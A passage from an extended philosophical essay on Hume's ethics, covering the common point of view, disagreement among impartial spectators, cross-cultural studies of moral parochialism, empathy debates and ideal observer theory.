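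Hume's unwillingness to spend a shilling on the badly planned house shows that a corrected judgement may not move us even if it is a feeling. He explains that a sentiment must "touch the heart" to control our passions, but need only reach the imagination to influence our taste. A building that looks ready to collapse seems ugly even when we are sure that it is sound. Hume calls this displeasure a kind of fear, but says it feels different from the fear of standing under a wall that we think will fall. If moral approval is like this, the sister could sincerely disapprove of how her brother treats his clerks and never mention it to him.

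Cohon goes further and argues that approval is not itself a motive. She compares it with pride, which for Hume directs our attention to ourselves without giving us any goal to pursue. Approval similarly assesses a person without giving us a goal. Cohon admires the sprinter Florence Griffith Joyner without wanting to be like her, and doesn't even like running. We also approve of people who lived too long ago for us to do anything for them. Approval can still influence conduct indirectly, because it is pleasant, and people may act well partly so that they can approve of themselves. Cohon's view explains why a corrected judgement so often leaves conduct unchanged. But it also gives Hume's claim that morality moves us to act a weaker meaning than his argument against the rationalists seems to require.

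Cohon names Elizabeth Radcliffe as an opponent on this point. In *Hume on the Nature of Morality*, Radcliffe argues that motives such as desire arise from past pleasures and pains, not from beliefs about future ones. Somebody who has enjoyed a cool drink on a hot day wants another, and reasoning then directs the desire to a drink they have never tried. Similarly, a clerk who has been happy under a considerate employer might want to work for another she knows only by reputation. Radcliffe also thinks that people can moderate their feelings by taking a broad perspective, which mutes their intense personal feelings and draws their attention to feelings that people generally share. Her view makes it easier to see how a corrected judgement could keep some connection with action.

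In a 1994 article on motivating sentiments and the common point of view, which Chamberlain quotes, Radcliffe writes of "how we would feel" if our particular perspectives did not influence us. That sounds like the prediction that worries Cohon. But in *Moral internalism and moral cognitivism in Hume's metaethics*, Radcliffe (2006) argues that Hume's theory of mind allows a moral judgement to be a belief and also to motivate by itself. If she is right, the sister's judgement could move her to act even if it were a belief about what she would feel. Hume would still have to explain how such a belief could come from feeling and not from reason.

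Moral feelings might also guide motives that people already have. According to *Hume's Peculiar Sentiments*, moral feelings come from an "extensive sympathy" that does not vary as ordinary sympathy does, and they redirect our natural passions and desires. For example, the sister might already want her brother to do well out of affection, and her disapproval might lead her to urge him to treat his clerks better instead of helping him hide their complaints. Hume leaves unclear how the interests of the people affected could counterbalance our own "even in practice", and this would help explain it.

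## Why should different judges reach the same verdict?

Hume set out to explain why people agree, so he needs different judges to reach the same verdict when they make the same correction, whether to their feelings or only to their words. But the sister and one of the clerks might both set aside everything they stand to gain or lose from her brother and still think differently of him.

### What appears the same to everyone

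Hume's argument by elimination for the common point of view is also his main argument that judges will agree. Set out in full, it has five steps:

1. Each spectator has their own interests and pleasures, which differ from other people's.
2. Spectators who judge a character by their own interests and pleasures will therefore not agree.
3. They can agree only if they choose a common point of view, from which the character appears the same to all of them.
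4. The only interests and pleasures that appear the same to every spectator are those of the person judged and of people connected with that person.
5. So these interests and pleasures alone are the standard of virtue.

The second step is a little too strong. The people living next door to the rowdy tavern all slept better after the magistrate closed it, so they could agree in their judgement of him without looking beyond their own interests. But they would agree only as long as those interests coincided, and their agreement would not include a visitor from another county.

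The third step makes the common point of view necessary for agreement, but Hume also needs it to be sufficient. He comes closer to saying so later in the *Treatise*, where he writes that our sentiments "concur with those of others" only when we consider how a passion helps or harms the people who deal with the person who has it (quoted in Ben-Moshe, *Hume's General Point of View*).

Whether Hume's conclusion follows depends on what "appears the same" means in the fourth step. It could mean that all spectators can discover the same facts about who gained and who lost. That is plausible, but people who know the same facts can still feel differently about them. Or it could mean that all spectators have the same feelings about those gains and losses. They would then agree, but Hume's own account of sympathy implies that they don't all feel the same.

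### Ann and Ben

Ben-Moshe credits the philosopher Stephen Darwall with the objection that spectators sympathise more with the members of a person's circle who are closer to them. Even if a spectator sets aside their own relation to the person judged and attends to that person's circle, they will still be closer to some of its members than to others.

Suppose a master joiner is very strict with his two apprentices. Ann learns her trade so well that his strictness benefits her by 6, while Ben dreads every morning and is worse off by 4. Two spectators, one from Ann's village and one from Ben's, have nothing to gain or lose from the joiner. Each sympathises fully with the apprentice from their own village and half as much with the other.

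| Spectator | Weight for Ann | Weight for Ben | Overall feeling |
|---|---|---|---|
| From Ann's village | 1 | 0.5 | 6 − 2 = +4 |
| From Ben's village | 0.5 | 1 | 3 − 4 = −1 |

The first spectator approves of the joiner's strictness and the second disapproves. They know the same facts, and both have sympathised with everyone the trait affects.

If a spectator gives Ann's feelings a weight of *a* and Ben's a weight of *b*, the result is 6*a* − 4*b*. This is negative only when *b* is more than one and a half times *a*, so a slight preference for Ben would not change the verdict. If the joiner's strictness had helped both apprentices, all spectators would approve, whichever apprentice they preferred, and would differ only in how strongly. Darwall's objection is therefore strongest where a trait helps some people and harms others. Kindness and honesty benefit nearly everyone who deals with a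 person, which may be one reason people agree about them more readily than about strictness or ambition.

Hume can reply with his claim that we do not consider whether the people affected are our acquaintances or strangers. A spectator who follows this rule will give Ann and Ben equal weight and so approve, whatever that weight is. But then the agreement comes from the rule, which nothing in the five steps supports. Agreement requires only that everyone use the same weights, not that Ann and Ben be weighted equally. If all spectators counted Ben twice because he had served longer, they would get 6 − 8 = −2 and disapprove. The need to agree is a reason to share a set of weights, but not a reason to choose any particular set.

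On some readings of Hume, moral feelings don't vary with distance, so the problem would not arise. If they come from the unvarying "extensive sympathy" that *Hume's Peculiar Sentiments* describes, both spectators should feel the same about the joiner. Ben-Moshe replies that Hume would still need to show that people attain this kind of sympathy. On Chamberlain's reading, approval depends on how much happiness we associate with a type of trait, so it makes no difference which apprentice lives nearer. But someone who has mostly known apprentices like Ann may associate strictness with skill, while someone who has mostly known apprentices like Ben may associate it with misery, so they could disagree even if distance had no effect. How much distance affects people's moral judgements is partly a question for experiments.

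### Partial knowledge and biased circles

People may also show different traits to different members of their circle, an objection Ben-Moshe finds in Cohon and in Annette Baier, another commentator on Hume. If the joiner is harsh with his apprentices but patient with his customers, a spectator who knows only the customers will judge him more favourably than one who knows only the apprentices. This objection is less serious than Darwall's, because the spectators could correct their verdicts by comparing what they know. Hume's test of character already requires them to consider the joiner in every relation of life.

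A circle may also be prejudiced, an objection that Ben-Moshe credits to the Hume scholar Jacqueline Taylor. Suppose the joiner takes on a boy from a family that the town despises, and treats him as fairly as any other apprentice. The boy benefits, but the customers, the neighbours and the other apprentices are all annoyed. A spectator who sympathises with everyone in the circle will share many people's annoyance and only one person's gratitude, and so may disapprove of the joiner's fairness. Other spectators who follow the same procedure may disapprove too, in which case they would agree with one another only because they all share the circle's prejudice.

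Cohon replies that Hume was explaining why moral judgements are as uniform as they are, not saying what would justify them. If so, the prejudiced town is no problem for him, since an accurate theory of why people agree should allow that they sometimes share a prejudice. Ben-Moshe answers that Hume does care whether moral judgements are correct, because he writes of "a right or a wrong taste in morals" and of a "rule of right". Cohon's reply also does not help with Ann and Ben, where Hume's account fails as an explanation because the two spectators disagree even though each has set aside their own interests and sympathised with the joiner's circle.

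Other commentators look for a justification in Hume's remark, at the end of the *Treatise*, that our moral sense approves of itself when we reflect on it. Ben-Moshe objects that Hume makes very little of this remark, and that prejudiced people may reflect in prejudiced ways. The townspeople could reflect on their contempt for the boy's family and approve of it.

### The principle of humanity

In the *Enquiry*, Hume starts from the idea that when we call someone vicious, we expect others to share our feeling. He concludes that morality must depend on a feeling that everyone shares, so that the same conduct wins general approval, and that extends to everyone, so that we can praise or blame even the most distant people.

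Ambition and vanity do not meet these conditions. If two ambitious men want the same post, one of them will be disappointed if the other succeeds. A man's vanity concerns only the few people who know his name. Hume says he leaves such passions out of his account "not because they are too weak", but because they do not have the right direction. He thinks only the principle of humanity, the concern for human good that everyone shares to some degree, meets both conditions.

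Hume says this concern may be too weak to move even a finger, provided that it gives people a "cool preference" for what helps mankind over what harms it. His evidence in *Why Utility pleases* is that nobody out walking would tread as willingly on another person's gouty toes as on the pavement, unless they had a quarrel with him. A purely malicious person would approve of everything that the rest of us condemn, and so would be an exception to Hume's claim that everyone shares this concern. Hume doubts that any such person has existed. Timon of Athens, known as the man-hater, embraced the young Alcibiades because he expected him to bring calamity on the city, but Hume suspects that even Timon was partly putting on an act.

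A weak preference like this can settle a case where everything else is equal, but the joiner's strictness is not such a case. Both spectators wish Ann and Ben well, but they disagree about whether her gain outweighs his loss. Hume also says in the *Enquiry* that praise and blame grow stronger with a judge's humanity, connection to the people affected, and vividness in picturing their happiness or misery. The spectator from Ben's village is more closely connected to Ben and can probably picture his mornings more vividly. So Darwall's objection applies to the *Enquiry* as well.

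Geoffrey Sayre-McCord, whom Ben-Moshe quotes, holds that once we take up the common point of view, only our humanity operates, and that this humanity is the same in everyone. Ben-Moshe replies that this depends on what "humanity" means. If it means an unvarying sympathy, Hume still has to show that people can attain it. If it means benevolence, people have very different amounts of it. The second point is hard to deny, since Hume himself says that some people have much greater concern for mankind than others.

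The principle of humanity is more useful to Hume where a practice benefits everyone. Taylor (2015), in *Justice, Sympathy and the Command of our Esteem*, argues that it strengthens his case for the useful virtues, especially justice. Since Hume thinks that the whole scheme of justice benefits every individual, two spectators who care about different people should both approve of it, though perhaps not equally.

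### Agreement through conversation

Hume also thinks conversation helps produce agreement. The more we talk with other people, he says, the more familiar we become with the general preferences that make moral discussion possible. He adds that we have to make our sentiments "more public and social" in calm judgement and discussion.

Conversation can do this by spreading information. The spectator from Ann's village may never have heard how unhappy Ben is, and the one from Ben's village may not know how much Ann has learned. Conversation can also spread feelings directly, through sympathy. In his lecture notes *History of Modern Ethics*, Darwall compares moral discussion to the tuning of a large orchestra. People express their feelings, others pick them up, and gradually they all come to feel alike. He contrasts this with the view of Francis Hutcheson, an earlier philosopher who thought that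 a universal moral sense made moral judgements true or false. On Darwall's reading of Hume, whatever validity these judgements have comes from the consensus that discussion creates.

But people who adjust their feelings to one another can come to agree on any verdict. Hume's own examples of how society strengthens a shared feeling are riots, factions and panics. The town's contempt for the boy's family probably spread through conversation too.

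Taylor (2002), in *Hume on the Standard of Virtue*, gives argument a larger role. She thinks the method of correction in the *Treatise* does not establish why the corrected feelings should count as moral judgements. She finds a better account in the *Enquiry*, where judges need certain virtues of good judgement and must attend to the cultural and historical origins of the norms for these virtues. In a passage that Ben-Moshe quotes, she says judges "construct a common point of view through conversation and argument". They draw on their own experience of human character rather than on the reactions of the circle around the person being judged.

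On Taylor's account, someone could reply to the townspeople that their annoyance is mere prejudice and should not count against the joiner. The spectators from the two villages could also notice that they disagree because of where they live, and decide to give Ann and Ben equal weight, but nothing guarantees that they will. In the *Treatise*, agreement is supposed to follow because the interests of the circle appear the same to everyone, whereas on Taylor's reading judges have to work to reach agreement and may fail.

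Hume's text partly supports Taylor, but one important sentence is ambiguous. Hume says that the "intercourse of sentiments" makes us form a general standard. Taylor takes him to mean that we arrive at the standard by conversing. Ben-Moshe points out that he could instead mean that we form the standard in order to converse, just as a desire for ice cream can make someone go to an ice cream parlour. He also notes that the sentence appears in the *Treatise*, so it is poor evidence that Hume changed his mind between the *Treatise* and the *Enquiry*. Chamberlain agrees with Taylor that the *Enquiry* puts more emphasis on conversation, but does not think this improves Hume's account of how we come to share a standard. Ben-Moshe proposes combining the two books, so that spectators first sympathise with members of the person's circle and then reason together.

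### The man of merit in Fourli

If people form their moral standards in conversation, societies that rarely talk to one another might form different ones. Hume considers how different they can be in *A Dialogue*, a short piece published with the *Enquiry*. A traveller called Palamedes describes a country named Fourli, where everyone regards a man called Alcheic as a perfect character. Alcheic has married his sister, courts a male student and has killed his own child. He is most celebrated for joining a conspiracy to murder Usbek, a friend who had once saved his life and left him a large part of his fortune. The whole country also applauded when Alcheic later hanged himself.

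Palamedes then reveals that he has been describing the Greeks, especially the Athenians, under invented names. Usbek is Julius Caesar, so one of the murderers is the Brutus whom Hume ranks above a diligent servant in the *Treatise*. The narrator responds by describing the French as they might appear to an Athenian. They take pride in affairs with their friends' wives and fight duels to the death over a joke. Parents shut some children up in convents so another can inherit everything. Palamedes concludes that custom, fashion and law are the main sources of moral judgement.

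The narrator compares the Greeks and the French to the Rhine and the Rhone. The two rivers rise in the same mountains and gravity moves both, but the Rhine flows north and the Rhone south because the ground slopes differently. Similarly, he says, both peoples praise only what they find useful or agreeable, and differ for other reasons.

Judges may disagree because they have different beliefs about what is useful. The Greeks and Romans praised the killing of tyrants because they thought it protected public liberty. The narrator of Hume's "A Dialogue" says that proof of how much harm assassination does would have changed their minds. A trait may also be more useful in some circumstances than in others. People value courage more in wartime, and a taste for luxury that would ruin a Swiss may encourage industry in France or England. Hume can explain these differences well, because two judges who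 knew all the relevant facts could agree about both societies.

The narrator's account of adultery is less helpful to Hume. He says the French have chosen to give up some domestic happiness for easy and open company. He regards both as good but hard to combine, so some nations will favour one too much and some the other. Early habits can also give people a lasting preference for useful qualities over agreeable ones, or for qualities that benefit society over those that benefit their possessor. An Athenian and a Frenchman could therefore know the same facts and still disagree, as the spectators from the two villages did.

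The narrator considers such differences minor. He lists many qualities that both peoples would admire, including good sense, humanity, courage and fidelity, and says that the merit of older people is much the same everywhere. In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals*, Hume also observes that every language has words like "merciful" and "grateful", which always express high praise. But as Millican's example of pride showed, people can use the same words of praise and mean different things by them.

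Calling a quality "useful" also leaves open whom it is useful to. To show how secluded Greek women were, the narrator mentions a lawsuit in which the orator Demosthenes had to prove that a woman was living with her brother. Apart from a doctor's evidence, he could prove it only by having her female slaves tortured. The narrator does not comment on the torture. Two societies could agree to praise only what is useful or agreeable and still disagree because one of them hardly counts its slaves' interests.

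### Pascal, Diogenes and the monks

Palamedes' last example is the hardest for Hume. The Greek philosopher Diogenes renounced comforts to depend on nobody, while Blaise Pascal, a French mathematician and religious writer, tried never to forget how dependent he was. Diogenes thought he ought to love his friends and scold them. Pascal tried to be indifferent to his closest relations and to love his enemies. Both men were widely admired in their own time. The narrator answers that an experiment that succeeds in air may fail in a vacuum, and that nobody can say what will please people who lead such "artificial lives" under the influence of superstition or philosophical enthusiasm.

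This sets Pascal's admirers aside without explaining them the way the narrator explained the Athenians. It is also hard to reconcile with his earlier claim that people have only ever called a quality a virtue because it was useful or agreeable. By Hume's description, Pascal practised austerities "merely for their own sake, and in order to suffer as much as possible".

Hume could have given a better answer, because he also says that Pascal despised this life in comparison with the next. Someone who expects God to reward fasting thinks it is extremely useful to the person who fasts. Hume and the monk then share a standard and disagree about whether the reward exists, much as Hume and the ancients disagreed about the effects of assassination. But Hume would then have to admit that fasting is a virtue if the monk is right about heaven.

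In the *Enquiry*, Hume blames superstition for any admiration of monkish virtues such as fasting, and says that people who judge by their "natural, unprejudiced reason" accept a quality as a merit only if it is useful or agreeable. If admiring fasting is enough to show that someone is prejudiced, this claim is true by definition, and no admirer of fasting could count as evidence against it.

Hume offers some independent evidence of prejudice. He holds that education can create a moral feeling with no natural basis, citing superstitious practices as an example. If he is right, people who have not been taught the religious beliefs behind fasting should rarely admire it, and one could check whether this is so. He also remarks that a gloomy enthusiast may become a saint after death, but that hardly anyone wants him as a friend while he is alive. This suggests that even believers find such people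 unpleasant company, though it does not show that their admiration is mistaken.

Commentators disagree about whether Hume's theory supports his verdict on the monks. *Hume's Remarks About "Monkish Virtues"* reports, at second hand, Lottenbach's charge that the theory supports the monks' defenders equally well. It also describes a reply by a Professor King, who thinks Hume's reference point is the morality of "common life". That would explain why Hume discounts people who withdraw from ordinary society, but many who honoured monks were farmers and shopkeepers who lived within it. Davie (1999), in *Hume on Monkish Virtues*, accepts that Hume's attack fits a particular view of a desirable life but questions whether it is consistent with the rest of his philosophy.

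According to *What's Wrong with Monkish Virtues?*, Hume ultimately lets consensus settle disputes about which qualities are virtues, and usefulness matters only through its influence on people's reactions. On this reading, Hume would not have to define the monks' admirers as prejudiced. But it seems to imply that fasting would become a virtue if enough people came to admire it, which Hume would surely have denied.

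In the conclusion of the *Enquiry*, Hume says he is at least as certain of his account of merit as of any other truth he has reached by reasoning. But he begins to doubt it when he considers that people have measured the earth and explained the tides, yet still dispute the foundation of morals. He suspects that if so obvious a theory were true, everyone would have accepted it long ago. This dispute is about why people are admirable, though, and the guests who praised Cleanthes could have disagreed about that without thinking any less of him. Pascal's admirers are a more serious problem for Hume because they disagree with him about who is admirable.

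## Do people judge near and distant conduct alike?

The variability objection depends on the claim that the same person will condemn a theft in China or ancient Greece just as much as one next door. Hume treats this as common knowledge. Psychologists have since tested it by asking people to rate acts that differ only in when or where they happen.

If ratings fall with distance, participants may have corrected their first feelings only partly, or not at all. Equal ratings would be consistent with Hume's account, but equally consistent with a rationalist account like Clarke's.

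### Tomorrow and next year

In psychology, construal level theory implies that people should judge distant wrongdoing more harshly than near wrongdoing. The theory holds that people think of distant events in general terms and of near ones in detail. Eyal, Liberman and Trope (2008), in *Judging near and distant virtue and vice*, reasoned that general terms bring moral principles to mind, whereas details often supply excuses. They asked 58 people in Israel to imagine three stories happening either the next day or the next year. In one story, a brother and sister have sex, but they use contraception and agree to do it only once. Those who imagined the acts happening the next year judged them more harshly. In the last of the paper's four studies, 47 people also rated good deeds, such as adopting a disabled child, as more virtuous when they were distant.

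These results did not hold up well. In four experiments, reported in *Construal levels and moral judgment*, Gong and Medin (2012) prompted people to think either abstractly or concretely and found that concrete thinking made judgements more extreme. When they repeated the comparison of tomorrow with next year on 36 Americans, they got the opposite of the Israeli result.

Žeželj and Jokić (2014), in *Replication of Experiments Evaluating Impact of Psychological Distance on Moral Judgment*, tried to settle the question with larger samples of psychology students in Belgrade and a preregistered plan. On a scale from −5 (very wrong) to +5 (completely acceptable), 116 students gave the three stories an average of −2.44 if they happened tomorrow and −2.32 if they happened next year, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When the Israeli, American and Serbian data were pooled, the averages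 for 210 people were −2.89 for tomorrow and −2.76 for next year, which is still compatible with a modest effect of time in either direction. Another 84 students rated good deeds, and again the date made no reliable difference.

The judges' country mattered far more than the date. In one story, someone dusts with the national flag. Israelis rated this −2.48 on average and Americans −0.83, while Serbs rated it +0.59, slightly on the acceptable side.

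Žeželj and Jokić did confirm one of the Israeli findings. Their students judged acts more severely from the viewpoint of a specific person they knew (3.91 on a five-point scale of wrongness) than from their own (3.47). This suggests that a judge's standpoint affects how severe they are, but it is weak evidence about how people judge distant conduct, because the acts were no further away. Like Gong and Medin, Žeželj and Jokić also found that concrete thinking led to harsher judgements. Students who had just listed how to stay healthy condemned wrongs more strongly than students who had listed why they should.

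None of this tests Hume's view closely, because a year from now is much less distant than ancient Rome and several of the stories describe odd acts that harm nobody.

### Seven societies

Fessler, Barrett and colleagues (2015), in *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies*, came much closer to Hume's examples. They interviewed 237 adults, mostly in small farming and fishing communities, about seven serious wrongs: a man robs a stranger, beats his wife without provocation, injures a friend who had hurt him by accident, cheats a customer, spreads a false rumour, bribes a witness or commits rape. Participants rated each act on a five-point scale from "extremely bad" to "extremely good". They then rated it again, supposing that a local authority had called it "not bad", that it had happened long ago, or that it had happened far away in another society.

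In all seven societies, people on the whole judged the acts less bad if they happened long ago or far away. Approval by an authority had the same effect in four of the seven. Fessler and colleagues explain this by what they call moral parochialism. Condemning a neighbour can deter him and improve one's local reputation, but condemning a remote stranger brings few such benefits. They think evolution therefore gave people weaker reactions to remote wrongs.

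Piazza and Sousa (2016), in *When injustice is at stake, moral judgements are not parochial*, reanalysed the same answers by counting how many still put the act in one of the two "bad" categories and how many were no less severe than before. The table gives their percentages for time and place.

| Society | Still bad if long ago | Still bad if far away | No softer if long ago | No softer if far away |
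|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tsimane', Bolivia | 77 | 84 | 59 | 67 |
| Shuar, Ecuador | 92 | 92 | 78 | 75 |
| Karo Batak, Indonesia | 91 | 91 | 67 | 63 |
| Storozhnitsa, Ukraine | 89 | 88 | 56 | 57 |
| Sursurunga, Melanesia | 97 | 98 | 81 | 82 |
| Yasawa, Fiji | 86 | 83 | 75 | 73 |
| California | 90 | 89 | 81 | 80 |

Averaged over the seven societies, 71 per cent of responses were no less severe when the act happened long ago, and the figure was the same when it happened far away. Piazza and Sousa conclude that most people treat unjust harm as wrong everywhere. They also doubt that a change from "extremely bad" to "bad" means much.

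In their reply, *Moral parochialism misunderstood*, Fessler, Holbrook and colleagues (2016) say they never predicted that most people would change their answers, let alone come to find a distant rape acceptable. Many participants, they say, would have repeated their first answer to look consistent. They argue that the relevant evidence is the direction in which the others moved. On their count, more than nine times as many people softened their judgement as hardened it when the act was long ago, and more than eleven times as many when it was far away. Piazza and Sousa's percentages imply a smaller imbalance in the same direction, of less than three to one across all the questions. Some of the imbalance may come from the scale, since anyone who began at "extremely bad" could only soften. But Fessler and colleagues repeated the analysis with two categories, bad and not bad, and still found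 parochialism in six of the seven societies.

Each side is right about one part of Hume's premise. People who judge an act wrong when it happens nearby almost always judge it wrong at a distance too. In most responses, participants also blamed the distant act as much as the near one, but in some they did not, even though they rated the two versions one after the other and could easily have made the ratings equal.

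A later study suggests that wrongs distant in place or time seem a little less bad, but still very bad. In *Moral parochialism and causal appraisal of transgressive harm in Seoul and Los Angeles*, Holbrook, Yoon and colleagues (2022) asked 52 people in Seoul and 69 in Los Angeles to rate six of the seven wrongs on a nine-point scale, where 1 was extremely bad and 5 was neutral. In Los Angeles the average rose from 1.98 to 2.23 for acts far away and 2.31 for acts long ago. In Seoul it rose from 2.01 to 2.61 and 2.64 respectively. The researchers did not register their plan in advance, but the result agrees with the earlier one.

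Participants may have assumed that people in distant places had excuses, but this is unlikely to account for most of the softening. The Koreans put the wrongs down to circumstances far more than the Americans did, and in both cities such explanations had almost no connection with how wrong people thought the acts were. Hume could easily accept any softening that did come from excuses, because participants would then be judging a different act.

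### A child on a waiting list

A rating does not measure what a participant feels or would do. In 1995 the psychologist Daniel Batson and his colleagues published two experiments that help to separate judgement, feeling and action. In the first, participants acted as supervisors and assigned other people to tasks. Those encouraged to feel for one particular worker were more likely to give that worker preference. Yet the participants who showed this preference agreed with everyone else that favouritism was less fair and less moral. In the second experiment, participants could move a child called Sheri Summers from a waiting list into a group that would get help immediately. Those encouraged to feel for her were significantly more likely to move her.

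In the first experiment, feeling changed what people did but not what they thought was right. Hume describes the same pattern when he says that our passions often fail to follow our corrected judgements. But Batson used "empathy" to mean a concern for someone that fits how they are faring, which is closer to pity than to Hume's sympathy. Such feelings don't always affect conduct. In another experiment, 476 people chose how to split ten euros with a stranger, and encouraging them to empathise with the stranger strengthened their feelings but didn't increase the amount they gave.

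Batson's results support the philosopher Jesse Prinz's view that empathy is a poor basis for morality. In *Against Empathy* (2011), Prinz uses "empathy" for what Hume calls sympathy. He agrees with Hume that moral judgements consist of feelings, but argues that we don't need empathy to have those feelings and that its biases can make it harmful.

One of his arguments is that a spectator's feelings differ from those of the person affected. If you help someone, they feel grateful, but a spectator who approves of you feels admiration. The victim of a robbery may feel vulnerable, while the spectator is angry with the robber. This is a good objection to the view that approval is just the other person's pleasure, passed on to the spectator. A sentence or two in Hume suggest that view, but his theory needs only that the shared pleasure cause a further feeling about someone's character.

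Prinz also denies that empathy has to come before moral judgement. He thinks we can denounce Nero without thinking of anyone he harmed. Once we classify an act as stealing, we disapprove immediately because we have learned to react that way. Hume can accept much of this, since his general rules already let us approve of a generous man in a dungeon, even though he benefits nobody.

Hume and Prinz still disagree about how we learned to react that way. Hume would say we learned by sympathising with people who suffer from theft. Prinz thinks punishment is enough. A child whose parents shout at her or send her to her room comes to associate hurting others with her own distress, and she copies the outrage she sees in adults. He adds that young psychopaths lack fear and sadness as well as empathy, so they may fail to learn moral rules because punishment has little effect on them. This plausibly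 explains how a child picks up a rule, but not why adults in so many places punish harm. Sympathy is one obvious answer.

Prinz's complaint about bias is harder to dismiss, since Hume himself says that sympathy favours people who are close to us. Kauppinen (2013) replies in *Empathy, Emotion Regulation, and Moral Judgment* that regulated empathy is what matters for moral judgement. This is essentially Hume's answer too, because he never makes uncorrected sympathy the standard. Batson's supervisors support the reply as an account of judgement, since even those who favoured one worker could see that this was unfair. But they favoured the worker anyway, so the reply does less to defend empathy as a guide to action. In a companion paper, extracted in *Not By Empathy Alone*, Prinz grants that a capacity for empathy might make us better people. His objection is to putting it at the centre of moral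 life.

### Which judgements survive distance

Prinz and Chamberlain both suggest that we disapprove of an act as soon as we classify it as theft. If so, a theft long ago should seem as bad as one today. Most participants in the seven societies answered that way, but some judged distant acts less harshly. Their answers count against this view, unless they reflect something other than moral disapproval. They are easier to explain on the usual reading of Hume, where moral feelings weaken with distance and people correct them imperfectly.

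The premise is best supported for harms that people see as unjust. Sarkissian and colleagues found an apparent exception. They described a man stabbing a passer-by to test a new knife, and two judges who disagreed about whether this was wrong. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that at least one judge must be mistaken. The average was 5.4 when both judges were American, 4.4 when one belonged to an isolated Amazonian people, and 3.2 when one was an alien. Sousa, Allard and colleagues (2021), in *Folk Moral Objectivism*, suspected that participants thought the remote judge had misunderstood the stabbing, perhaps as a ritual the victim had agreed to. When they changed the design to address this, most participants held that only the judge who condemned the act was right. Further studies confirmed that people answered this way because they perceived the harm as unjust. However,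 all the participants lived in the United States, and they assessed whether a distant judge can be mistaken, not how bad a distant act is.

Even among unjust harms, societies differ in which wrongs people judge the same way regardless of distance or authority. Fessler and colleagues found that judgements of cheating in the market were among the least affected by either for the Shuar and the Ukrainian villagers, but among the most affected for the Tsimane', the Yasawans and the Californians. The students in Israel and Serbia disagreed about whether dusting with a flag, an act without a victim, was wrong at all.

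There is much less evidence about praise, although Hume first states the variability objection in terms of esteem for virtue. The studies of good deeds compared only deeds set tomorrow with deeds set next year. Fessler and colleagues review experiments in which people judged members of their own group more extremely than outsiders, both favourably and unfavourably. If that is generally true, an English spectator may esteem a kind Englishman somewhat more than an equally kind foreigner.

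Still, the variability objection requires only that praise and blame vary much less with distance than sympathy does. A shift of about half a point on a nine-point scale is compatible with that. But Holbrook and colleagues did not measure what their participants felt, so we cannot tell from their ratings how much further sympathy fell than blame.

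## Is the standard the verdict of an ideal observer?

We can learn from surveys how many people condemn a distant theft as harshly as a near one, but not who is right when they disagree. One proposal is that the right verdict is the one an ideal observer would give. An ideal observer is an imagined judge who knows all the facts and has no bias. Many philosophers have attributed this proposal to Hume. It would help with the two spectators who disagree about the joiner, since one of them may know less than an ideal observer or care too much about the apprentice from their own village.

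### Firth's observer

The American philosopher Roderick Firth gave the best-known version of the theory in a 1952 article, "Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer". Ben-Moshe, in *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory*, quotes Firth's formula. To say that an act is right is to say that any ideal observer would react to it in a certain way under certain conditions. Firth's observer has six characteristics:

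1. Omniscience about non-ethical facts. The observer knows everything about an act except whether it is right.
2. Omnipercipience. The observer can imagine all these facts as vividly as if they were in plain view.
3. Disinterestedness. The observer wants nothing for any particular person or country just because of who or what it is.
4. Dispassionateness. The observer has no emotions, such as jealousy or personal hatred, towards particular people as such.
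5. Consistency. The observer always reacts to the same act in the same way.
6. Normality in all other respects.

Firth concluded that any plausible description of this observer would be "a partial description of God". Such an observer would know how much Ann had learned from the joiner and would imagine Ben's dread as vividly as Ann's pride in her work. Neither apprentice would seem closer than the other, so Darwall's objection would not arise.

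The observer's knowledge excludes ethical facts because the theory would otherwise be circular. It would define right acts as those that would be approved by someone who already knows which acts are right. Taliaferro (2005), in *Ideal Observer Theories of Ethics*, reports the charge that the definition is still circular because impartiality is itself a moral ideal. He replies that philosophers disagree about whether impartiality is morally desirable, which suggests that it is not an obvious moral ideal. But impartiality could be a moral ideal even if philosophers dispute it, so his reply does not fully answer the charge.

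Sayre-McCord (1994), in *On Why Hume's “General Point of View” Isn't Ideal–and Shouldn't Be*, names Firth himself and the political philosopher John Rawls among those who have found an ideal observer in Hume. Their reading is understandable, because Hume defines virtue in the *Enquiry* as whatever quality "gives to a spectator the pleasing sentiment of approbation", and readers naturally suppose that he means a well-informed, unprejudiced spectator. His comparison of virtue with colour also suggests this. Harman (1986), in *Moral Agent and Impartial Spectator*, explains that on a spectator theory an act is wrong if it would displease impartial people who knew the facts, even if everyone likes it now, much as a red object is still red when yellow light makes it look orange.

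The theory has to explain why the observer approves of anything. The observer cannot approve of an act because it is right, since on this theory the approval makes it right. Harman points out that Hume can answer by appealing to sympathy. Firth's conditions specify what the observer knows and which attachments the observer lacks, but they leave much of what the observer cares about unspecified.

Richard Brandt, another American philosopher, defended a version of the theory but objected that fully informed observers might still disagree. Two observers could know everything and favour nobody, yet react differently because they had acquired different attitudes. One might weigh gains and losses equally, and so approve of the joiner's strictness, since Ann gained more than Ben lost. The other might feel that misery matters twice as much as an equal benefit, whoever suffers it, and so disapprove.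 Firth's formula requires that any ideal observer would react in the same way, so if both of these observers are ideal, the joiner's strictness is neither a virtue nor a vice.

Thomas Carson, a later defender of the theory, allows that ideal observers may disagree. On his view, some moral questions may have one answer for everybody while others do not. Taliaferro has argued that there is no reason to suppose that ideal observers would disagree. But he would then have to say what is wrong with one of the two observers, even though neither lacks information or favours either apprentice.

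### A standard that people can use

Sayre-McCord thinks that Hume's judge is not an ideal observer and that this makes Hume's theory better. His argument starts from people's need for a steady standpoint they can all take up. Their private reactions conflict, and not only because they are selfish. For example, a father may object to how another parent treats his son, even though she acted only out of concern for her own child.

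In a passage that Kawall (2006) quotes in *On the Moral Epistemology of Ideal Observer Theories*, Sayre-McCord grants that an ideal observer's verdicts would be stable and would presumably not conflict, but he objects that we have no way of telling what they would be. For example, an ideal observer judging a careful village midwife would count everything that followed from her care, including the crimes of one baby she saved and the good that another's grandchildren will do. Her neighbours know almost none of this. If they tried to estimate the observer's verdict, they would disagree about it just as they already disagree about her effects, so the ideal observer would not help them settle anything.

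From the common point of view, her neighbours need to consider only how such care usually affects mothers, babies and others who deal with a midwife. Most neighbours already know this from experience. The group they have to consider varies with the role of the person judged. Sayre-McCord notes that Hume often judges a statesman by the welfare of the statesman's whole country, but not of other countries.

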